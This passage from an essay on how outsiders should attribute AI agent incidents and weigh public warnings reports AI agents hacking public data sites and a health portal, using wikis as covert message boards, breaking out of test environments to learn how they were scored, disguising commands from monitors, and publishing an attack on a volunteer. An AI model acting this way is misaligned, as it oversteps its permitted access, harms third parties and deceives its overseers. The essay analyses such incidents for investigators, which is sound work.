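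The table contains a subtler mistake of the same kind. A customer who rents an OpenAI model may well use Azure and have agents that call themselves OpenAI's, so those two clues tend to appear together even when OpenAI is not the operator. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 such cases, OpenAI runs the agents in 2,000, a customer runs an OpenAI model in 1,000, and somebody with no connection to OpenAI runs them in 7,000. If customers' agents show the names and the Azure addresses as often as OpenAI's own, and the averages in the table stay the same, about 600 OpenAI cases, 300 customer cases and 43 others show both clues. Of these, 180, 15 and 2 respectively also show the timing clue.

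OpenAI was therefore the operator in 180 of the remaining 197 cases, or 91% instead of 96%, which doubles the chance of a wrong accusation. However, an OpenAI model was involved in 195 of the 197, or 99%. The same clues are much stronger evidence of who developed the model than of who operated it, and an outsider who writes only "OpenAI's agents" obscures that difference.

Real investigations have this problem too. Reuters noted that many of the investigators who found further sites after the DSEWiki report had matched strings of data from the German wiki, so their finds are not independent reasons to blame OpenAI. The arithmetic is useful mainly because it makes the outsider ask how often somebody else would leave the same clue. A figure of 91% calculated from guesses is itself a guess, and a public notice should not present it as a measurement.

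### Wording for degrees of confidence

US intelligence agencies also have to report conclusions from incomplete evidence. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) known as ICD 203, gives analysts two sets of words for probability, with a percentage range for each word.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
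| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive strongly encourages analysts to stick to one set of terms. On this scale, the library's mistake about customers would have changed "very likely" to "almost certain". Most readers have never seen the scale, so an outsider who uses it should print the probability range next to the term.

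Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the amount and quality of the evidence and how well the analyst understands the subject. Someone can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. To keep the two apart, ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The library could write: "OpenAI very likely (80–95%) ran these agents. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it depends on guesses about how other companies' agents behave." The directive doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence, so outsiders have to explain what they mean by these terms. The Center for Internet Security's *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques* ties the levels to the number, variety and reliability of the sources.

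Several other rules in the directive suit outsiders well. Analysts must separate evidence from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives, and, where appropriate, say what new evidence would change their minds. They also must not avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong. This last rule matters because vague wording can look like caution. "The traces are consistent with OpenAI's agents" is true of almost any trace, but readers could reasonably take it as an accusation.

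### What Transluce attributed to OpenAI

The two Transluce reports show how attribution can differ between incidents. The report of September 23 described attempts to hack three public data providers: the University of New Mexico's digital library on May 25 and 26, the statistics site Data USA on May 28, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government health agency, on June 20 and 21. Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the agents on DSEWiki because they shared targets, tactics and timing. OpenAI had by then confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, so this link also connected those attempts to the company. The researchers made no such link for New Mexico, although the earlier wiki report had shown agents interacting with all three sites.

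The timing is probably the strongest of those grounds. Much of the activity on urlquery collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki, which is hard to explain unless the same operator was behind both. Shared targets are weaker evidence, since any company's agents would visit the same sites if they were working through the same public question set. Shared tactics may partly follow from shared targets, because agents that meet the same obstacle may find the same way around it. Similar requests continued until at least September 16. They may have come from OpenAI too, but if they did not, the technique is less distinctive than it looked.

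The report's timeline marked evidence as either "higher confidence" or "moderate confidence". The text described the signs of activity in November 2025 as weaker, since those attempts were less sophisticated and might have involved other agents. The researchers also suggested that the agents may have learned to get round restrictions over several training runs, but said the evidence did not prove this. That caution was wise, because a change of model or task between November and May could have produced the same progression.

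A week later, the most direct clue to OpenAI was the "oai" tag in the Education Department requests. The tag is self-reported, so anyone could have added it, and only about 5% of the requests had it. The letters also stand for the Open Archives Initiative, whose protocol libraries use to exchange catalogue records, though it is hard to see why that would turn up in a query about school bullying. Together with the match to a benchmark question, the tag makes an OpenAI model a good guess, but it is weaker evidence of who was running the model.

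Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the requests sent to Library and Archives Canada. They had 899 requests from May 28 and June 9 about divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of them carried attacks. The agents had used the same Portuguese archive as earlier agents, looked for the same sort of obscure information and probed for weaknesses. These are all similarities of method, which another company's agents might share. On the ICD 203 scale, "we do not confidently attribute" could mean anything from "unlikely" to "very likely", so a range would have told readers more. But the decision to treat this case differently from the Australian one was sound.

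The Australian events have been confirmed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a breach of a government portal for Medicare statistics, and OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend". The government could examine its own systems, but it was not confident about what the agent had been doing until OpenAI briefed officials that week, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

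However, the activity OpenAI confirmed may differ from what the researchers found. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament, reports that an agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the health institute, then broke into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19. The attempts on the institute that Transluce found came later, on June 20 and 21. Either the agent went back after the breach, or other agents tried the same place. Transluce's report did not include the successful break-in, though Transluce had warned that its records were incomplete. The date of the breach was also unclear at first, because Albanese had given it as July 18. It was still June 18 in New York when the agent broke in, so somebody may have got the month wrong.

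### Whether the agent had instructions

An agent's harmful action can leave the same public trace whether the agent chose it, the operator ordered it, the operator gave a broad instruction such as to get the answer by any means, or a stranger planted instructions in a page the agent read. Transluce's match with a benchmark question suggests that the Education Department agents had an ordinary search task, which makes an order to hack less likely. The operator could still have added such an order to the public question. The full prompt would resolve most of this uncertainty, but outsiders rarely have it.

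In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun published a blog post accusing Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib volunteer, of prejudice. Shambaugh could not tell from the post whether an AI agent had acted alone. Willison (2026) thought the code the account had offered was clearly AI-generated, and said the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in its profile suggested OpenClaw, a program that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. This was reasonable evidence that an AI was involved, but a person could have told the agent to write the attack or written it in the agent's voice. Matt, in *Misaligned PRs*, remarked that people had started to worry about humans posing as bots, though a comment from the same account looked to him like a real bot's.

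Press coverage did not help Shambaugh decide what the evidence showed. In a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he complained that Ars Technica had attributed quotes to him that he never said, and the outlet admitted that AI had fabricated them. Articles about an incident usually repeat the affected party's account, so they add little independent evidence even when they quote it correctly.

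The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to a copy of Shambaugh's account on Longterm Wiki, the operator described the agent as a social experiment and said they had switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. They did not explain why they had left it running for six days after the attack on Shambaugh. The published instructions contained no order to attack him, which makes it more likely that the agent acted by itself. But an operator has an obvious motive to blame the agent, and nobody outside can check whether those were the only instructions. One developer's logs might not have settled the matter either, since they would have covered only part of the agent's work.

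Access to the agents' reasoning can considerably change what an investigator concludes about an incident. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, including the raw reasoning, and relied heavily on AI to do so. An outsider might have inferred ordinary theft from Hugging Face's logs, which showed stolen passwords and internal data. The transcripts suggested that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their hacking exercises were scored. Many of them had exercises that were accidentally impossible, and they wanted to fool the program that they believed would score them. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway, partly to help the other agents.

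Even this evidence had gaps. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, so the inside record was partly unreliable. OpenAI set the period the investigators studied and could redact what they published, and the investigators could not run the main model themselves. Their remit also excluded whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. According to The Decoder, METR had argued before this work began that a full investigation needs the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. An outsider has none of these, so they should normally describe what an agent did and leave its motive open.

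### What the company knew

"The company knew" can mean that its computers recorded something, that an employee saw it, or that people with authority understood it and could have acted. Only the last implies a decision to stay silent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, from OpenAI's own account, that the company had missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. On June 27, for instance, staff followed up an alert about unusual network activity, traced it to evaluations and decided the run didn't need to stop, according to the timeline on collusion.wiki. They knew about the activity, but this doesn't show that they understood what the agents were doing.

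For DSEWiki, the outside evidence consisted of visits from addresses related to OpenAI. A single visit could have been an accident or an automated check, but visits from 33 addresses in one day make that very unlikely, so employees had probably seen the wiki by late June. The visits don't show what those employees concluded or whether they told anyone senior.

Reuters needed sources inside the company to go further. In *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said attempts to widen the investigation had met resistance inside OpenAI, including from legal advisers. The company denied that its legal team had discouraged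 the investigation. Nolan (2026) treated the story's circumstantial evidence and its comments from unnamed employees as separate support for the claim that OpenAI knew. The two do support each other, but "weeks" before September 4 could easily mean August, so the inside sources do not confirm that officials had known since June.

OpenAI acknowledged on September 5 that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). This established whose agents they were, but not what the company had known. Calcalist noted that OpenAI did not immediately explain what it had known or why it had waited.

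The evidence about the Medicare breach is better because it includes dated documents. Information Age reported that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and emailed the agency responsible on September 10. The company therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told the affected party. The public learned the August date only after the Australian government released the documents in late November at a senator's request. An outsider writing in September could have shown only that OpenAI knew by September 10.

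## How earlier alarms went wrong

The report on DSEWiki held up, but some other warnings have not. In each case below, people noticed something and drew a conclusion that was wrong or went beyond their evidence. These cases were chosen because the warnings failed, so they can't show how often such warnings are wrong. Estimating that would require a set of warnings chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out.

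A state intelligence centre and a Texas constable made these mistakes too. Neither was an outsider, and both had better access to the evidence than most outsiders get. The oldest case has nothing to do with AI, but someone investigating an AI agent could easily make the same mistake. The errors fall into five kinds, though some cases involve more than one.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Cases |
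|---|---|---|
| Misread output | Someone takes text that a model invented for a record of something real | ChatGPT "leak", 2025 |
| Wrong actor | The event or text is real, but somebody else was behind it | Illinois water pump, 2011; Moltbook, 2026 |
| Missing alternative | The evidence also fits an ordinary explanation that nobody considered | Apple Card, 2019; Tesla crash, 2021; technology outages, 2026 |
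| Hypothetical reported as event | A story about what could happen turns into news of what did | US Air Force drone, 2023 |
| Overcounting | Several reports of one problem look like several problems | Irregular, 2026 |

### Private data that a model had invented

On May 29, 2025, a researcher who goes by requilence noticed that an OpenAI speech-to-text service was turning some long recordings into unrelated text. The text was in several languages and read like answers to questions the researcher had never asked. Requilence concluded that the service was exposing replies meant for other ChatGPT users, which could include personal data, business plans or private code.

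The most convincing example was a detailed financial analysis of an obscure company in Kazakhstan, with ratio calculations and Cyrillic headings. As a test, requilence asked ChatGPT for the same analysis with web search switched off, and it answered that it had no specific financial statements for that company. The researcher reasoned that the figures must have come from another person's session, in which search had been on.

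Requilence then followed nearly all the customs of software security. The researcher sent an encrypted report to OpenAI's disclosure address on the first day and a reminder on June 10, but received only an automatic acknowledgement. Requilence had avoided OpenAI's bug bounty platform because its terms forbade publication even after a fix. On July 15, after 47 days (slightly more than the 45 that many security researchers treat as standard), Requilence published a warning that advised users not to share sensitive material with OpenAI's models and gave no instructions for triggering the flaw.

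OpenAI's security team replied the next morning. When a recording was close to the 1,500-second limit, a bug deleted all of the input. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. With no input, the model picked a random first token and continued from there. The output was fluent, as it nearly always is from such models. Nobody's data had leaked. Requilence rechecked the Kazakh analysis and found that most of its figures were round numbers, such as 17,000,000, and did not match public filings or press reports. The researcher added OpenAI's explanation to the warning and apologised.

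The test with ChatGPT had measured the wrong thing. A model may admit that it doesn't know a company's revenue when asked, yet make up a figure when it is halfway through writing a financial report. The fluency of the text wasn't useful evidence of a leak either, because a real leak and an invention would both almost certainly produce coherent text. In the terms of the library example, the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

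The suspicion was reasonable, because in March 2023 a bug had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The easiest check was to compare the figures with the company's filings, but requilence did this only after OpenAI had answered. A common test for leaks is to plant an invented phrase in a second account and see whether it appears elsewhere. It would have helped little here, because with so many users the phrase might never have appeared even if the leak had been real.

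The finder followed the disclosure procedure but still drew the wrong inference. The procedure can correct a mistaken finder only if someone at the company replies. OpenAI responded less than a day after the claim became public, so a human reply in June would probably have prevented the false alarm. Leaving out the technical details would have protected users if the leak had been real, but it also kept readers from noticing the round numbers. Showing a few samples privately to someone who knew how language models fail might have avoided both problems.

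OpenAI had an interest in an explanation that involved no leak, and it had already deployed a fix, so outsiders could no longer reproduce the bug. The round, incorrect figures are the best independent support for its account.

### A contractor on holiday and people posing as bots

In November 2011 a pump failed at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman checked the control system's logs and found a login from a Russian internet address five months earlier. On November 10 the state's intelligence centre reported that hackers had stolen passwords from a software supplier, broken into the system and destroyed the pump. Joe Weiss, a specialist in the security of industrial equipment, made the report public a week later. Newspapers described the incident as possibly the first foreign cyberattack to damage an American utility.

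The login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. He had been on holiday in Russia when the district asked him to look at some data. The log showed his username next to the Russian address. On November 22 the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI said they had found no evidence of an intrusion. That was 12 days after the intelligence centre's report and five days after it became public. Mimlitz told Wired that one phone call to him would have cleared the matter up.

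The investigators had the relevant log but read the wrong part of it. They also linked the login to the pump, though the two events were five months apart and only suspicion connected them. For an AI incident, the equivalent check is to ask the affected party whether it had authorized anyone to use the account or run an agent on the site.

People alarmed by Moltbook mistook human activity for AI behaviour. The site opened in late January 2026 as a social network where AI agents would post and humans would only watch. Within days, screenshots spread in which agents appeared to propose private channels or a secret language that people could not read, and some readers took this as plotting. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, looked into three of the most popular screenshots about private communication. Two led to accounts whose human owners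 were marketing messaging apps for AI agents, and the third showed a post that did not exist. In early February the security company Wiz reported that Moltbook had no way to check whether a poster was an AI, and that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents.

Correcting the Moltbook alarm took only a few days because anyone could look up the original posts and the accounts behind them. That check would have caught the most widely shared examples before they spread. It would not have settled what the genuine agents were doing, since an owner can tell an agent to write about conspiracies, and a model trained on a lot of science fiction may do so unprompted. The debunking also didn't show that agents never use public sites to coordinate, and anyone who concluded that it did would have been poorly prepared to understand DSEWiki seven months later.

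### Ordinary explanations that nobody tried

On November 7, 2019, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Hansson called the card's algorithm sexist. Customer service staff could not explain the decisions, and within days New York's financial regulator had opened an investigation into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

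The regulator, the New York State Department of Financial Services, published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021, 16 months after the first complaint. The department had examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination. Women and men with similar credit records had received similar results. Many couples had assumed that sharing money would give them the same credit limit, but the bank judged each applicant on their own income, debts and credit history. Someone who has mostly used a card in their spouse's name may have little history of their own. The department still criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency.

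Comparing a married couple does not separate the effect of sex from that of credit history. That requires comparing many men and women with similar credit records, and no outsider had the data to do it. Hansson could show only that the bank had treated two people in one household very differently and could not tell them why, and he was correct about that. The legal finding also leaves part of the wider argument open, because the law lets lenders rely on credit histories even where women have had fewer chances to build one. The Apple Card warning is therefore better described as disputed than as false.

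The claim about a driverless Tesla fared worse. On April 17, 2021, a Model S hit a tree in Spring, Texas, and burned, killing two men. Rescuers found one body in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. Mark Herman, the local constable, told reporters that his investigators were certain nobody had been in the driver's seat. Many people concluded that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had been driving.

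The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents in the United States, reported in May that a home security camera had filmed the owner getting into the driver's seat. In October, six months after the crash, it added that the steering wheel damage and recorded data indicated a driver had been in that seat on impact. He had presumably climbed into the back to escape the fire. In its final report, in February 2023, the NTSB attributed the crash to excessive speed and the driver's impairment by alcohol and sedating antihistamines.

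The position of a body after a fire is poor evidence of where the person sat before it. Checking the camera footage would have revealed the error within a day or two. Investigators also found that Autopilot's automatic steering was not available on that stretch of road. An outsider with a similar car could have tested this.

A few days after the crash, the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports tricked a Tesla into driving on a closed track with an empty driver's seat. The test revealed a real flaw and made the story from Spring more plausible, but it could not show that anyone had exploited the flaw in that crash. Similarly, an outsider who knows that a model is capable of something may conclude too quickly from a suspicious trace that the model did it.

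### A thought experiment that became a test

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator refused permission for some strikes, the drone killed the operator. After being trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. The society put a summary on its website, and at the start of June the story spread around the world.

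The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. On June 2 Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment. The denial came about a day after the story began to spread widely, though the summary had been online for about a week. By then some readers believed that a drone had killed a real person, which Hamilton had not claimed.

This error was hard to catch because the speaker was an insider talking about his own field. Reporters could still have asked when the test took place, who ran it and whether any record existed. Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible, and the scenario may usefully illustrate how a badly chosen reward can go wrong, although it was not an incident. An outsider who hears a striking example at a conference needs to find out whether it happened before passing it on.

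### One problem counted four times

The breaches during Irregular's tests of AI models were real, but outsiders miscounted them. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in on August 4, Meta confirmed one the same week, and Google confirmed three on September 18. Anyone following the announcements could easily conclude that four companies had independently lost control of their models.

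Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the shared cause. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Anthropic found the breaches while reviewing 141,006 test runs and told Irregular on July 27. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later.

On August 5, Willison (2026) created a blog tag to track accidental cyberattacks. In the same post, he noticed that Irregular appeared in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts. Irregular described the first three companies' cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to Martin (2026) in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Comparing the companies' posts was therefore enough to correct the count within a week of the first announcement. But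 Constantin (2026) still had to explain that the breaches were not separate breakouts when she covered Google's admission in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

The right number depends on what one counts. There was one faulty testing arrangement and four developers, and Anthropic's three incidents alone involved six runs and three models. The number of organisations is less certain. The companies' disclosures add up to eight, with three each for Anthropic and Google and one each for OpenAI and Meta. However, in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google tests, a fictional target shared its name with a real company or website. If Irregular gave all three developers the same exercise, one real organisation could have been counted three times, which would reduce the total to six.

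An alarm can also treat separate events as one. Constantin's phrase "one incident" fits the cause better than the events. The open connection explains how the models reached real systems, but not what they did there. In all four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised at some point that its target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. A newer research model stopped its attack when it realised its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The Hugging Face hack was a separate incident, because OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was meant to be closed. The breaches in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute were also separate, because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access.

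Some descriptions were wrong, as well as the count. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), published the next morning, implied an escape in its headline, but Anthropic had found no deliberate attempt at one. Anthropic has reason to prefer the milder description, though OpenAI and Irregular gave the same account of the fault. The headline also said that two of the three victims "didn't even notice". Anthropic had reached only two of them by the time of its announcement, so readers could wrongly infer that the third had noticed.

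An outsider could also have counted too few developers. On August 7, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the problem had affected other clients. Six weeks later, after Google's admission, Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). In August, an outsider could accurately have said that one shared cause had affected at least three developers.

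### Separate outages read as one attack

In November 2026 many people made the reverse mistake and saw a single cause behind several unrelated failures. On November 13 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the United States for about four hours, and Microsoft's email service failed around the same time. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had trouble on November 16, followed by Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency the next day. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that people online immediately blamed AI agents. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports that others assumed the FAA's problem came from a new AI tool. The secretary of homeland security also suggested that AI systems that write code might be contributing.

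ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) collected the organisations' explanations, which were different and mostly mundane. At the FAA, work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable had flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system. Chase blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update, while the NSA's slowdown came during scheduled maintenance. Microsoft cited a months-old bug combined with more traffic and less server capacity. On November 18 Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate and not a coordinated attack.

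The first official explanations came within days, but the more precise one for the FAA ground stop took more than two weeks. Scripps News' *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026) traced the flood of messages to incompatible routers. The Irish Times' *Contractor errors and network glitches led to US air travel outage* (2026) reported that the agency's head blamed contractor errors and network glitches.

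If people had checked how often large outages normally happen, they would have had less reason to suspect a common cause. Downdetector, which collects user complaints, received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the week ending November 16, the most in a year. Yet Walker reported only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five would be typical. Both figures can be right because a failure at a company with millions of customers generates far more complaints than one at a small company. People noticed that the week was unusually disruptive and assumed there had been an unusual number of failures.

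*Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a rumour that a global blackout would happen on November 17. The rumour apparently grew out of a planned test of the US emergency alert system, and one popular video suggested that the blackout might be an "AI takeover". Apple and the NSA did have problems that day, and the prediction was vague enough for a believer to treat the coincidence as partial confirmation. As far as Wilkins's account shows, nobody who spread the rumour had named either organisation in advance.

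Bots helped spread such theories but don't explain most of them. PeakMetrics, a company that monitors social media, estimated that suspected bots wrote about 30% of the conspiratorial posts. Sabin also gave a comparison for an outage at the software company Workday, where suspected bots wrote 34% of the conspiratorial posts and 27% of the others, a small difference. A lack of information probably mattered more. Speculative posts about Microsoft nearly tripled on the second day, when the outage had lasted more than 12 hours.

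AI may still have played an indirect part, because companies are hurrying to fix security holes before attackers can use AI to find them, and rushed fixes can break things. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were an old kind of cascading failure and had nothing to do with AI-written code. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science, complained in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that no one had "fully explained anything". In late November, an outsider could accurately have written that officials had found neither an attack nor a common cause, but nobody had enough evidence to say that AI had caused the outages or to rule out that it had contributed to any of them.

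## Deciding whether a warning is worth the risk of error

How sure an outsider needs to be before giving a warning depends on how much it would help if the claim is true and how much damage it would do if the claim is false. An outsider who waits for proof may never warn anyone, because the operator usually has the records that would prove the claim. But publishing every suspicion will eventually cause a false alarm like the ChatGPT "leak".

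### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the claim is true, B the benefit of warning now if it is, and C the cost of a false alarm if it isn't. A warning gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth pB − (1 − p)C. Saying nothing counts as zero. Warning is therefore the better choice when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C/(B + C)

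If B and C are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the benefit is nine times the cost, it falls to 10%.

Weather researchers apply the same reasoning to people who must either pay for a precaution or risk a larger loss. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) traces this "cost-loss" structure to work from 1952. If a precaution costs K and prevents a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the danger is above K/L. This rule is equivalent to the earlier one, because a needless precaution wastes K (C) and a useful one saves L minus K (B).

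Suppose a public archive contains strange requests aimed at booking software that many small clinics use. A researcher who finds them thinks there is a 40% chance that an AI agent is copying patient records and a 60% chance that the requests are a harmless security test. Only a public notice would reach all the clinics. This example uses invented figures and measures every kind of harm in money.

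In the first version, any theft is still going on. If the theft is real, a warning would prevent $90,000 of harm. If the requests are only a test, a warning would cost $10,000, because clinics would take their bookings offline needlessly and patients would worry. The threshold for warning is therefore 10/(90 + 10), or 10%. The probability of a real theft is 40%, so the researcher should warn. The average gain from warning is 0.4 × $90,000 − 0.6 × $10,000, or $30,000.

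In the second version, the evidence is as good as in the first, but the requests stopped eight months ago and the clinics have since replaced the software. A warning could still help patients watch for fraud, but that is worth only $5,000, while a false alarm still costs $10,000. The threshold rises to 10/(5 + 10), or 67%, and a warning would lose $4,000 on average.

Passing the threshold justifies sending a warning, but not stating the claim as fact. In the first version, the researcher should warn the clinics and tell them that there is probably no theft. A notice that omitted that probability would be a premature alarm, even if the theft later turned out to be real.

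### Checking first, or claiming less

The researcher can also check before publishing. Suppose the rest of the archive's records would settle the question, and each day of delay allows another $6,000 of harm if the theft is real and continuing. A one-day check would prevent a false alarm, and a true warning would still prevent $84,000 of harm. The expected value of checking first is therefore 0.4 × $84,000, or $33,600, which is more than that of warning at once. A three-day check is worth only $28,800, which is less. Checking first and warning at once are worth the same if the check takes two and a half days, because the expected harm from waiting (0.4 × $15,000) then equals the expected cost of the false alarm avoided (0.6 × $10,000).

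Few checks are that reliable. If a one-day check caught 80% of false alarms but also wrongly dismissed 10% of real thefts, checking first would be worth about $29,000, slightly less than warning at once. Even a fairly good check may not be worth a day's delay when harm is continuing and the threshold is low. If the harm is long past, delay does almost no harm, so there is little excuse for not checking.

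The researcher could also publish a weaker claim, reporting the requests without mentioning theft and asking clinics to check whether anyone had ordered a test. Some clinics would ignore such a mild notice, so suppose it prevents $80,000 of harm if the theft is continuing, or $4,000 if it is over. If the requests were only a test, the notice would waste $1,000 of staff time.

| Choice | Average result if any theft is continuing | Average result if any theft is long past |
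|---|---|---|
| Publish the full warning now | +$30,000 | −$4,000 |
| Check reliably for one day, then publish if true | +$33,600 | +$2,000 |
| Check reliably for three days, then publish if true | +$28,800 | +$2,000 |
| Publish the weaker notice now | +$31,400 | +$1,000 |
| Say nothing | $0 | $0 |

The differences in the first column are small enough that slightly different guesses would change the order. But nearly any choice in that column is far better than silence, while in the second column only the full warning does harm. The researcher can also publish the weaker notice immediately, keep checking, and make the stronger claim if the records support it.

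Transluce published a limited claim on October 14, 2026, after a volunteer noticed searches for historical newspapers across five archives. It described the searches as "potential new task behavior" by an unknown model and operator. Naming the wrong company would have been harmful, and the archives could check their own traffic without knowing whose agents were involved.

A weaker claim is less useful when only the operator can stop the harm. An operator that doesn't recognise its own agents in a vague notice will leave them running, so leaving out the company's name may remove most of the warning's benefit. Telling the suspected operator privately can recover some of that benefit without a public accusation.

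### What false alarms do to trust

Part of C comes later, if people who remember a false alarm pay less attention to the next warning. The best evidence on this is from weather forecasting, where one agency warns the same people many times. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings in 2008 were false alarms, meaning that no tornado touched down in the warned area.

The share of tornado warnings that prove false differs from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used this variation to test whether false alarms lead to more deaths. They studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and controlled for other influences on casualties. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly the typical difference between areas, was associated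 with 12% to 29% more deaths. Areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the researchers could not measure, but the effect is large and deaths are hard to misreport.

Avoiding false alarms also has a downside. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that forecasters had recently adopted "a higher threshold for warning" without becoming more skilful. As a result, they were missing more tornadoes and giving people less time to take cover, though Simmons still saw merit in the change.

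*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which 354 participants used a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid to choose, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost far more. More false alarms made participants moderately less willing to follow the advice, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Stating the probability of freezing made participants more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

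These results probably apply best to people who get many reports from one sender, such as a journalist with a regular source. Most of the public hears about AI incidents from many unrelated groups and often never learns which warnings were false, whereas people warned of a tornado know by morning whether it came. But readers may not distinguish between the groups, in which case one outsider's mistake makes the others somewhat less credible. C should include that harm, even though the outsider who causes it will hardly notice it. Nobody seems to have measured it for AI warnings.

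Stating a probability should help outsiders too, though less than it helps forecasters, who can test their percentages against thousands of past nights. An outsider's 40% is mostly judgement. Still, a reader who sees "40%" knows that the claim may well be wrong, and is less likely to feel deceived if it is.

Lost trust also limits how low the threshold should go. If a warning might prevent a $10 million disaster and a false alarm costs $10,000, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.1%. An outsider who regularly warned at that probability would be wrong about 999 times in 1,000. People would stop listening long before the true warning came, and B would be close to zero. Because the formula evaluates each warning separately, anyone who expects to publish often needs a higher threshold than it gives.

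### Are false alarms rare?

Hansen and Tickner reached a more reassuring conclusion in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency: "fear of false positives is misplaced". They collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms about health or the environment. They found only four in which regulators had acted against a risk that wasn't there: the 1976 swine flu in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

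This goes further than their evidence. A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and there was at least "high confidence" (67–95%) in later evidence of no harm. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism didn't count because no regulator acted on it, although it frightened many parents. Most outsiders' warnings about AI are of this kind, and they can cause plenty of harm before any authority acts. The 88 cases also came largely from a few books and articles by critics of regulation, so four out of 88 isn't the rate at which warnings turn out to be false.

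Hansen and Tickner's review is better evidence that people often call a warning false too soon. Critics had said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, but a US government programme found damage to high-altitude spruce and fir. The review also cites leaked documents showing that some industries manufactured doubt about the risks of their products. An AI company that says a report is mistaken needs evidence, as does the outsider who made the report.

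### The burden on people who receive reports

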